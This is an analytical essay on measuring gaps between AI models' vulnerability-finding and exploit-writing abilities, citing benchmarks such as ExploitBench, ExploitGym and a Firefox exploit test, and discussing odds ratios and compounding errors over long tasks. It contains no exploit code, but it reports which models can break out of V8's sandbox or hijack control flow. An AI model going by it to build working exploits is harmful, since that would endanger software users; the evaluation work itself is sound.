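An evaluator who publishes the following figures lets readers recalculate the result by their own standard. The entries come from an imaginary search.

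| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Attempts and model fees, including failures | 1,000 attempts, $20,000 |
| Reports the agents submitted | 120 |
| Result of replay on a clean copy | 80 reproduced, 30 not reproduced, 10 shown to be wrong |
| Reports that cross the boundary written down beforehand | 70 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities, with the rule for merging | 50 |
| Of these, unknown to anyone else when found | 46 |
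| Maintainers' verdicts on the 50 | 30 accepted, 10 rejected, 10 waiting |
| Maintainers' severity ratings for the 30 | 2 high, 8 medium, 20 low |
| Hours that people spent checking | 150 |

The maintainers accepted 30 of the 40 vulnerabilities they have judged, or 75%. Ten more are awaiting a verdict, so the final share will be between 60% and 80%. The evaluator should report that range with the date of the count.

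The model fees come to $667 per accepted vulnerability. If an hour of checking costs $100, checking adds $15,000 in total and raises the cost per accepted vulnerability to $1,167. If the 28 lesser vulnerabilities count for nothing, the two high-severity ones cost $17,500 each. A company choosing a tool may care most about the cost per high-severity vulnerability, while someone testing whether a model can find flaws at all may care more about the 50.

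To compare two models, the evaluator should put their reports through the same steps and count them at the same stage. Counting reproduced crashes for one model and accepted vulnerabilities for the other would favour the first even if the models were equally good. If people judge the reports, the evaluator should also mix the two sets and remove the models' names, since a reviewer who expects more from one model may judge its doubtful reports more leniently.

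## How far apart the models are

The gap between two models can look large or small depending on how the evaluator states it, even after both models' reports have gone through the same checks. Published comparisons mostly use percentage points, a ratio, an odds ratio or a number of months, and which of two gaps looks bigger can depend on the measure.

### Four ways to state a gap

Suppose an old model and a new one take three imaginary tests.

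| Test | Old model | New model | Gap in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 10% | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Medium | 45% | 55% | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 90% | 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 11 |

The three gaps are nearly the same in percentage points, but scores near either end of the scale can't differ by much. No model can beat a score of 90% by more than ten points, so a test that has become too easy makes models look close.

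The ratio of the success rates is large only for the hard test. It doesn't show that on the easy test the new model fails a tenth as often as the old one. Ratios are also unstable when the old model rarely succeeds. If the hard test has 100 tasks, the old model solved one of them, and solving a second by luck would have halved the ratio.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). A 90% success rate gives odds of 9 (0.9 / 0.1) and a 99% rate gives odds of 99, so the odds ratio is 11. Because the odds ratio treats the hard and the easy test alike, it is the most useful of the four measures for comparing a hard security benchmark with an easy general one. The new model is 1.1 times as likely to succeed on the easy test, but an odds ratio of 11 is easy to misread as "11 times as likely".

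An odds ratio has no finite value if one model never succeeds, and impossible tasks shrink it. Suppose half of the flaws in a benchmark are impossible to exploit. On the other half, the old model succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 90%, which gives an odds ratio of 9. On the whole benchmark they score 25% and 45%, and the odds ratio falls to about 2.5.

To state a gap in months, an evaluator finds when the leading models first reached a trailing model's score. If a model released in June matches the best model of February, it is four months behind. A four-month gap can be a small difference in ability if the leading models barely improved after February, or a very large one if they improved sharply in April.

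### Crashes at 7,000 entry points

One of Anthropic's internal tests compares models at searching for flaws that nobody has pointed out. Carlini and colleagues run each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects. They grade the worst crash from each run on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, a complete control-flow hijack, in which the attacker chooses which instructions the program executes next.

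| Worst crash | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | "A handful" |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

The older models had 150 to 175 crashes at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2, or roughly 250 to 275 in total. The figure of 595 also covers both tiers, so the ratio is 2.2 to 2.4. Comparing 595 with the tier 1 figure alone would wrongly give a ratio of nearly four.

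Mythos Preview therefore crashed 8.5% of the entry points, against a little under 4% for each older model. The gap is about five percentage points, and the odds ratio is about 2.4. The counts are large enough that chance would shift this ratio by only about 15% in either direction, or somewhat more if many crashes come from the same projects. The post counts crashes, not distinct flaws, so the ratio for vulnerabilities could differ.

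The ten hijacks are much harder to interpret. A model that produces ten in one test could average anywhere from 5 to 18 over many tests, and a model that produces none could average up to about 4. So it isn't obvious that the gap at tier 5 is any wider than at the bottom.

To check this, suppose Mythos Preview was 2.3 times as likely as Opus 4.6 to produce a hijack, the same ratio as for simple crashes. Each hijack would then have a 2.3 / 3.3 chance, or 70%, of coming from Mythos Preview, and all ten would come from it about 3% of the time. If Sonnet 4.6 also counts as a separate model with no hijacks, the figure falls to about 0.2%, although two models from the same family probably fail for some of the same reasons. The gap is very likely wider for hijacks than for simple crashes, but a count of ten to none doesn't show how much wider.

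### 181 Firefox exploits against two

The most quoted comparison tests whether models can exploit flaws that have already been found. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, which Mozilla patched in version 148. Anthropic tested whether models could turn those flaws into working exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in "several hundred attempts". Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partially succeeded another 29 times by gaining control of a processor register.

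The post doesn't give the number of attempts for Mythos Preview, but it was probably 250. *Firefox 147*, a page of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports a rate of full or partial success of 84%, and the model's 181 full and 29 partial successes are exactly 84% of 250. If Opus 4.6 also had 250 attempts, the full success rates are 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6. The gap is then about 72 percentage points, the ratio about 90 and the odds ratio about 325.

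These attempts covered only a few flaws. The same notes describe a second version of the test that left out the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell to 4.4% in that version, and Opus 4.6's was about zero. Mythos Preview was still clearly the stronger model, with at least a partial success in 85.2% of these attempts, against 7.6% for Opus 4.6. But nearly all of the 181 successes in the first version depended on the two easiest flaws. The ratio of 90 therefore reflects repeated attempts at two flaws in one browser, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio on other software.

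### ExploitBench: one model pulls away step by step

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets, not only whether it finishes. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The agent gets the vulnerable code, the patch and a description of the flaw, and has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. Programs, not a model acting as judge, check for 16 capabilities grouped into five tiers.

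The third tier requires limited control of memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region meant to contain the damage. The fourth requires reaching memory outside the sandbox. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each tier in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Reached outside it | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
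|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |

The first column shows little, because the agent can see from the patch which lines are at fault. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by a factor of 1.4 at the second stage. It has about twice as many successes as the next-best model at the third stage and about ten times as many at the fourth, and it is the only model to succeed at the last. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the last stage, the chance that one of them would get all 18 successes would be about 1 in 130,000. Even allowing for chance, the true ratio at that stage is probably at least four, so this benchmark, unlike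 the crash ladder, shows the gap widening.

MiniMax M2.7 triggered 6 of the 41 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 37, a large difference on a task that amounts to building a proof of concept when given the patch. Only the leading models are close on this task.

The choice of harness changes the mid-ranked models' results considerably, but it doesn't come near to closing the gap at the top. When Lee and Brumley's software reminded the models to submit their work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. Mythos Preview gained control on 37 flaws instead of 35, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. In OpenAI's Codex software, GPT-5.5 ran its own code on one flaw, and its average run cost $10 instead of $51.

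The limit of 300 turns gives each model the same number of actions, but Mythos Preview cost four times as much per run as GPT-5.5. Results also varied by type of bug. Other models got furthest on one type of bug in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, but made no progress on bugs in V8's optimising compiler. Mythos Preview succeeded on both types, so a set with only the WebAssembly bugs would probably have shown a smaller gap.

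Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, independently ran its own version and also found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview achieved 57.2% of all the available capabilities, and GPT-5.5 achieved 40.7%. The ratio is only 1.4 because the score gives as much credit for reaching the flawed line as for taking over the program.

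### ExploitGym: 157 of 898 against 15

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to CyberGym, tests the same skill on many more flaws. The agent gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and must write an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. The 898 tasks come from ordinary programs (520), V8 (185) and the Linux kernel (193). Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the usual software defences switched off.

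An agent proves success by retrieving a secret value. A second model then reads the run to check that the agent used the flaw it was given. The table also shows how many exploits of the given flaw still worked when the researchers repeated the successful tasks with defences on.

| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Got the secret by any flaw | Given flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
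| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the given flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 1.7%. The gap is about 16 percentage points, the ratio is about 10 and the odds ratio is about 12. Allowing for chance, the ratio could be anywhere between 6 and 18. If exploits of any flaw count, not just the given ones, the ratio drops to 6.

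Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is much smaller: 1.3 to 1 on the given flaws, under 1.1 to 1 if any flaw counts, and 2 to 1 with defences on. Both models are from spring 2026, while Opus 4.6 is from February, so the tenfold gap is mostly between model generations rather than between leading developers.

The second column also contains a little evidence about discovery. GPT-5.5 got the secret 90 times through a flaw other than the one it was given, and Mythos Preview did so 69 times. Sometimes the agent came across a more useful flaw near the given one. More rarely, it judged the given flaw unusable and searched elsewhere in the code. But the programs are old versions with published flaws that a model may remember, so some of these may not be real discoveries.

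The gap between the models grows with the time limit. In a separate experiment with six hours per task, Opus 4.6 stopped improving after the first half hour, at about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits well after the second hour. The newer Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited, and its runs lasted 14 minutes on average.

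The test conditions also may not have been equal. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but the benchmark's own paper says Mythos Preview had an additional instruction file. Wang and colleagues don't report how Mythos Preview would have done without the file. Extra instructions are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, but the lead over GPT-5.5 is small enough that they might matter.

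Scores from different publications can't be compared, because test conditions can change them a lot. GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% on ExploitGym in the original paper, but a later Neowin article, *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, gives 25.95% for what appears to be the same model. The article also gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work.

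On CyberGym, the same two models scored 85.6% and 81.8%. The odds ratio between them is 1.3 on CyberGym and 1.9 on ExploitGym, so the gap is wider for exploits even after correcting for how CyberGym scores bunch near the top.

### Equal at finding, unequal at exploiting

The Firefox test, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all give the agent a known flaw, so they measure what it can do after discovery. Their ratios of 90 and 10 don't show how far apart the models are at searching a codebase.

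Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says the model is comparable to or ahead of Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on many general evaluations. It says Opus 5 has become better at identifying security flaws but is "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The numbers below come from an account of the card by NeuralTrust, a security company, and from onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*. In the OSS-Fuzz test, the agent gets a fully patched program and has to find a flaw and begin to exploit it, with no clue about where to look.

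| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | About 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | Not given | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is almost entirely in exploitation. The two models are level in the first row. In the second, Mythos 5 has about three times as many successes as Opus 5, though two equally good models would differ by this much about 5% of the time. In the third, Opus 5 succeeds 52.4% of the time and Mythos 5 succeeds 88.4% of the time, an odds ratio of about 7.

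But the first row also has a large gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, two consecutive models from one developer. The gap is 41 points, a ratio of 2.1 and an odds ratio of about 6. In the Firefox test, the odds ratio between them is about 11. Discovery can therefore separate models widely too, at least while the weaker one still misses most of the flaws. A score of 80% on this test is so far above Mythos Preview's 8.5% on the April crash ladder that Anthropic must have changed the targets or the scoring. Readers therefore shouldn't take the difference as three and a half months of progress.

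A broader but rougher survey also found exploits harder for models than vulnerability research. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models, including open and underground ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, all of them completed its vulnerability research tasks in 2026 and half produced working exploits. A year earlier, 55% had failed the basic research tasks and 93% had failed at exploits. If every model passes the research tasks, those tasks can no longer distinguish between models, even if the models still differ on harder code.

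Some tests combine both stages. In SCONE-bench, a model has to find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that controls money on a blockchain, and use it to steal simulated funds. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. The test had only 12 contracts, so this lead may come from just one or two valuable contracts that the next model missed. Smart contracts are also much smaller than the codebases in the other tests.

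### The same models on general benchmarks

To find out whether models differ more in security than in other areas, an evaluator needs to test the same models in both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports such results, all from CAISI's own runs, for three American models and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download.

Besides ExploitBench, the table includes CTF-Archive (a set of 285 hacking-contest challenges) and four general tests. In PortBench, a model rewrites a tool in another programming language, and in SWE-bench Verified, it fixes reported problems in real software. The last two tests consist of science questions. Scores are percentages.

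| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 92.9 |

Take Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2. They are 36 points apart on ExploitBench and 14 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, so in points the security gap looks two and a half times as large. The odds ratio takes four divisions and then two more:

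- SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview: 0.896 / 0.104 = 8.62
- SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2: 0.753 / 0.247 = 3.05
- Odds ratio: 8.62 / 3.05 = 2.8
- ExploitBench, Mythos Preview: 0.572 / 0.428 = 1.34
- ExploitBench, GLM-5.2: 0.214 / 0.786 = 0.272
- Odds ratio: 1.34 / 0.272 = 4.9

The security gap is still larger, but by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.5. Much of the apparent difference arose because scores on SWE-bench Verified were already close to the maximum.

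The next table repeats the calculation for every benchmark, always dividing Mythos Preview's odds by the other model's. A figure below 1 means the other model did better.

| Benchmark | Against GLM-5.2 | Against GPT-5.5 | Against Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 2.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| PortBench | 5.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
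| FrontierScience | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Mythos Preview's lead is generally larger in security than in science, but not consistently larger or smaller than in programming. Its largest gap over GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is on PortBench, which does not involve vulnerabilities. Its gap over GPT-5.5 is as large on SWE-bench Verified as on ExploitBench, and GPT-5.5 scores higher on the hacking challenges. "General benchmarks" is too broad a term for this comparison, because the result depends on whether they consist of long programming tasks or exam questions.

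These odds ratios are uncertain. For Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2, the 95% range is about 2.0 to 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified and 3.5 to 9.1 on PortBench. On ExploitBench, CAISI's margins of error give a range of 4.3 to 5.6, but those margins are about as small as they would be if all 1,968 results (41 flaws, 16 capabilities and three runs) were independent. The results are not independent, because a model that fails to trigger a flaw also misses the capabilities that build on it. The true range is therefore wider and may well overlap with the one for SWE-bench Verified. ExploitBench and PortBench scores also measure partial credit rather than the share of tasks solved, so their odds are only roughly comparable with the others.

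In the six tests, models differ more at exploitation than at answering science questions. None of the tests requires an agent to find an unknown flaw in a large codebase, so they don't measure how far apart the models are at discovery.

### The newest models

CWE-bench comes closer to measuring discovery, because its agents have to find the planted weaknesses before repairing them. It also covers the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra all passed between 64% and 67% of tasks on a single attempt, and the odds ratio between the first and the fourth is 1.1. The odds ratio between Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, which came last of the eleven models, is only 2.8, about the same as between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified.

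This is the best evidence against a large gap among today's leading models, although the scores depend on repair as well as discovery.

The gap also depends on the number of attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed all four attempts on 138 tasks, the most of any model, and passed some attempts but failed others on only 44. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks, so it gains more from retries and slightly outperforms Astra when given four attempts, at about a hundredth of the cost. A buyer who can check several patches and keep the good one may see no advantage in Astra.

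The ranking also changes with the programming language: Opus 5.5 led in C and C++, and Muse Wonder led in Go. Even the best agents stayed below 60% on the two hardest classes of weakness, which were authentication and the handling of requests across trust boundaries. The three leading models together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, while the best of them solved 198 alone.

The spread on CyberGym-E2E was much wider, from 37.9% for Opus 4.6 to 65.9% for GPT-5.4, but nearly all of it disappeared when Opus 4.6 could spend more than $10 per task. The newest models do pull ahead on harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although that tests attacking a network, not searching code. Anthropic said in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its security evaluations, including OSS-Fuzz,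 which scores both finding flaws and exploiting them. Opus 5 had matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws there but trailed it at exploiting them, so the lead of Mythos 5.1 could reflect a new gap in discovery or the old one in exploitation.

### How many months behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the leading closed models for years, and several institutes measure the gap in months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the two groups on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. CAISI estimates the lag in security and overall.

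| Model and kind of test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short security tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, simulated attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, security (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short security tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall (CAISI) | Not given | About 8 months |

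On the short tasks, the open models are less far behind in security than they are overall, which suggests that models don't differ more in security than in general. According to CAISI, GLM-5.2 trails by four months in security and six overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by five months in security and about eight overall. Only the long simulated attacks suggest a larger gap in security, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has few of them. On those, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the leaders.

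The comparison would have been different a year earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in security. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI used outside data to estimate a general lag of 4 to 8 months. These estimates come from different tests and methods, so a two-month difference between them doesn't mean much.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of the distance to the leading models when those models have just made a jump. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and matched a model from February, which put it four months behind. But in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest advances in security that AISI had seen. On CAISI's run of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 57.2% for a leading model.

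CAISI's combined index expresses the gap between models in odds rather than time. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the odds ratio of 4.9 on ExploitBench corresponds to about 276 points and the 2.8 on SWE-bench Verified to about 180. The index covers only what its underlying tests cover. For Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July, the security estimate rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the others.

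UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which the leading models do more reliably.

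At the top level of ExploitBench, where a model must exploit a flaw to run its own code, the strongest models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded on none. Mythos Preview had already succeeded on 18 in results published in May. Evaluators can't say how many months this gap represents until an open-weight model matches those results.

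## Why the models differ more here than on general benchmarks

Leading models differ more at writing exploits than at answering science questions, though not clearly more than at long programming tasks. The gap in finding vulnerabilities is less certain and depends heavily on the test. These gaps may come from real differences in ability, from how evaluators choose, score, pay for and publish their tests, or both.

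### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps and a single failure ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the task with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task in 8% of attempts, compared with 61% for a model that is right 99% of the time.

These two models would score four points apart on a test of single steps. The odds ratio between them rises from about 5 on one step to about 18 on all 50, so the wider gap isn't just an effect of using percentages. A search for a vulnerability often takes dozens of actions, while a model answers a science exam one question at a time.

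Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then gave it one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best model in that experiment, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15.

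They then gave leading models of the time a list of words all at once and found the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. This was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the p^n formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540, so both would score above 99.8% on a test of single steps.

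This shows that long tasks can separate models that look equal on short ones, but adding numbers is very different from searching a codebase. Sinha and colleagues gave the models the plan, whereas an agent looking for a vulnerability has to decide what to do next. A hard problem can also depend more on one good idea than on a long chain of correct steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits the same formula to mathematical puzzles, gives this as a reason not to take the formula literally. The FFmpeg flaw may be similar, since the hardest part was probably noticing that two number sizes didn't match.

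Exploits fit the formula better because each stage depends on the one before. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview triggered 1.4 times as many flaws as GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview gained control inside the sandbox on 95% of the flaws it triggered, and GPT-5.5 did so on 48% of its own, a ratio of 2. Of the flaws that gave each model this control, Mythos Preview reached memory outside the sandbox on 60% and GPT-5.5 on 15%, a ratio of 3.9.

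Multiplying the three ratios gives the roughly tenfold gap at the last of these stages. If the ratio had stayed at 1.4, the gap would have been only 2.6-fold. Compounding therefore explains part of the widening, but GPT-5.5 also fell further behind at each new stage. The last ratio is rough because GPT-5.5 got outside the sandbox on only two flaws.

### When agents notice their mistakes

The formula assumes agents never repair an error. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its steps but notices and repairs 80% of those mistakes. Only 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake, so it completes 50 steps 61% of the time, as often as a model that makes a fifth as many mistakes and repairs none.

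Whether an agent can repair a mistake depends partly on whether it gets a signal that it made one. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors. For instance, every agent that ran out of food eventually found some and ate. The agents did much worse when they had to prepare several stages ahead without an error message to prompt them.

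An agent searching for vulnerabilities gets feedback on some mistakes but not others. If it builds a file that fails to crash the program, it knows to try again. If it dismisses the flawed function as harmless, it gets no sign that it was wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how such early mistakes persist because the agent keeps reusing the wrong assumption and makes small repairs when it should recheck the whole plan.

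Without feedback, Qwen3.8-Max succeeded about 30 times as often as GLM-5.1 in SWE-Test. Feedback reduced that ratio to 2.4. Models may therefore differ most in the parts of a vulnerability search that give them no feedback, such as choosing where to look.

Better models don't necessarily repair a larger share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help. The strongest model in the comparison answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7% of its errors, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder. After corrections, GPT-3.5 was still wrong about five times as often as the stronger model. These models are old, and neither could run a program to check its answer.

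Earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's previous answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. Leading models now usually reason first, so this effect probably explains less of the gap than it would have in early 2025.

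### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the compounding idea to time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He used data from METR, an organisation that measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks and how often agents complete them. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need. Each agent then has a half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

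Under this model, the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 minutes for the 80% length and 59 minutes for the half-life. That ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes.

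In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data. With h as the half-life and t as the length of the task, the chance of success on this curve is

2^(−(t/h)^k).

The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

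The gap between models depends heavily on the value of k. Suppose two agents with half-lives of one hour and four hours attempt an eight-hour task. If k is 1, they succeed 0.4% and 25% of the time, a ratio of 64. If k is 0.6, they succeed 9% and 35% of the time, a ratio of about 4.

But the curve may have another cause. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce it even if the risk of failure never falls within any task. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent completes 90% of the easy one-hour tasks and 10% of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. If the risk is constant within each task, the agent completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, for an average of 41%. With a single half-life of one hour, the average would be 25%. The risk appears to fall because almost all the successes on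 longer tasks are on easy ones.

Zhao solves this by running each task more than once. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is also 41%, the average of 0.9² and 0.1². The success rate on two-hour tasks would be below 41% if the risk rose during a task and above 41% if it fell. This comparison works only if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths.

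In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the risk seemed to rise. In the newer release, that pattern disappeared for all ten of the strongest models when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. A rise could also just mean that long tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest. So the shape of the curve is still disputed, and none of this work tested agents on finding vulnerabilities.

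To test compounding directly, an evaluator could start agents at different points in the same search. One group gets the whole codebase, another gets the right file, and a third gets a correct description of the flaw and only has to build the input. Suppose model A succeeds at the three stages 60%, 50% and 80% of the time, and model B 40%, 30% and 60%. If the stages compound, the end-to-end rates should be 24% and 7%, a ratio of 3.3, even though A is at most 1.7 times as good as B at any one stage. If the measured end-to-end rates are higher than this, the agents probably repair early mistakes. The evaluator can check this by planting a false assumption in an agent's notes, much as Zhao proposes, and counting how often the agent corrects it.

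### General benchmarks with little room left

Odds ratios correct for some of the crowding of scores near the top of a general benchmark. However, faulty questions shrink these ratios, just as flaws that are impossible to find shrink them in a security test.

Suppose two models answer 99% and 95% of sound questions correctly, which is an odds ratio of 5.2. If 8% of the questions in the benchmark are faulty, the models score 91.1% and 87.4%, and the odds ratio falls to 1.5. An evaluator who compares this result with a security test where models score around 50% could conclude that the models differ more on security, when the faulty questions are the real reason for the contrast.

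Patching scores on CyberGym-E2E seem to be compressed in the same way. The three newest models scored similarly at repairing known flaws, but their end-to-end scores differed more. Results for the previous generation, which Shi and colleagues measured on the first 615 tasks, support this reading. Before patching scores bunched near the top, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex differed more at repairing flaws than at finding them. Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws and GPT-5.2-Codex 58.5%, an odds ratio of 3.3. On finding a crash, GPT-5.2-Codex led by 30.2% to 24.9%, an odds ratio of 1.3.

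The $10 cap held back Opus 4.5 in that comparison. Without the cap, it outperformed GPT-5.2-Codex end to end, but even then the odds ratio was only 2.

CAISI's programming results also suggest that models differ less on some general benchmarks because their scores are near the ceiling. PortBench left the models plenty of room to score higher, and it separated Mythos Preview from GLM-5.2 at least as much as ExploitBench did. A ceiling explains the science results less well, because FrontierScience also left these two models some room, yet the odds ratio between them was just 1.7. They may be closer in scientific knowledge than in long technical work.

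An evaluator could test whether the ceiling on general benchmarks explains the difference by comparing the models on security and general tasks of similar difficulty. To select the tasks, the evaluator runs a separate reference model several times on a large pool of each kind, keeps the tasks that the model solves about half the time, and removes faulty ones. If the gap between the compared models' scores is no larger on the security tasks than on the general ones, the ceiling was responsible.

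### All-or-nothing scores

An exploit that completes nine of ten necessary steps usually counts as a failure. The table shows how a score based on this rule changes as a model steadily improves.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 3% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
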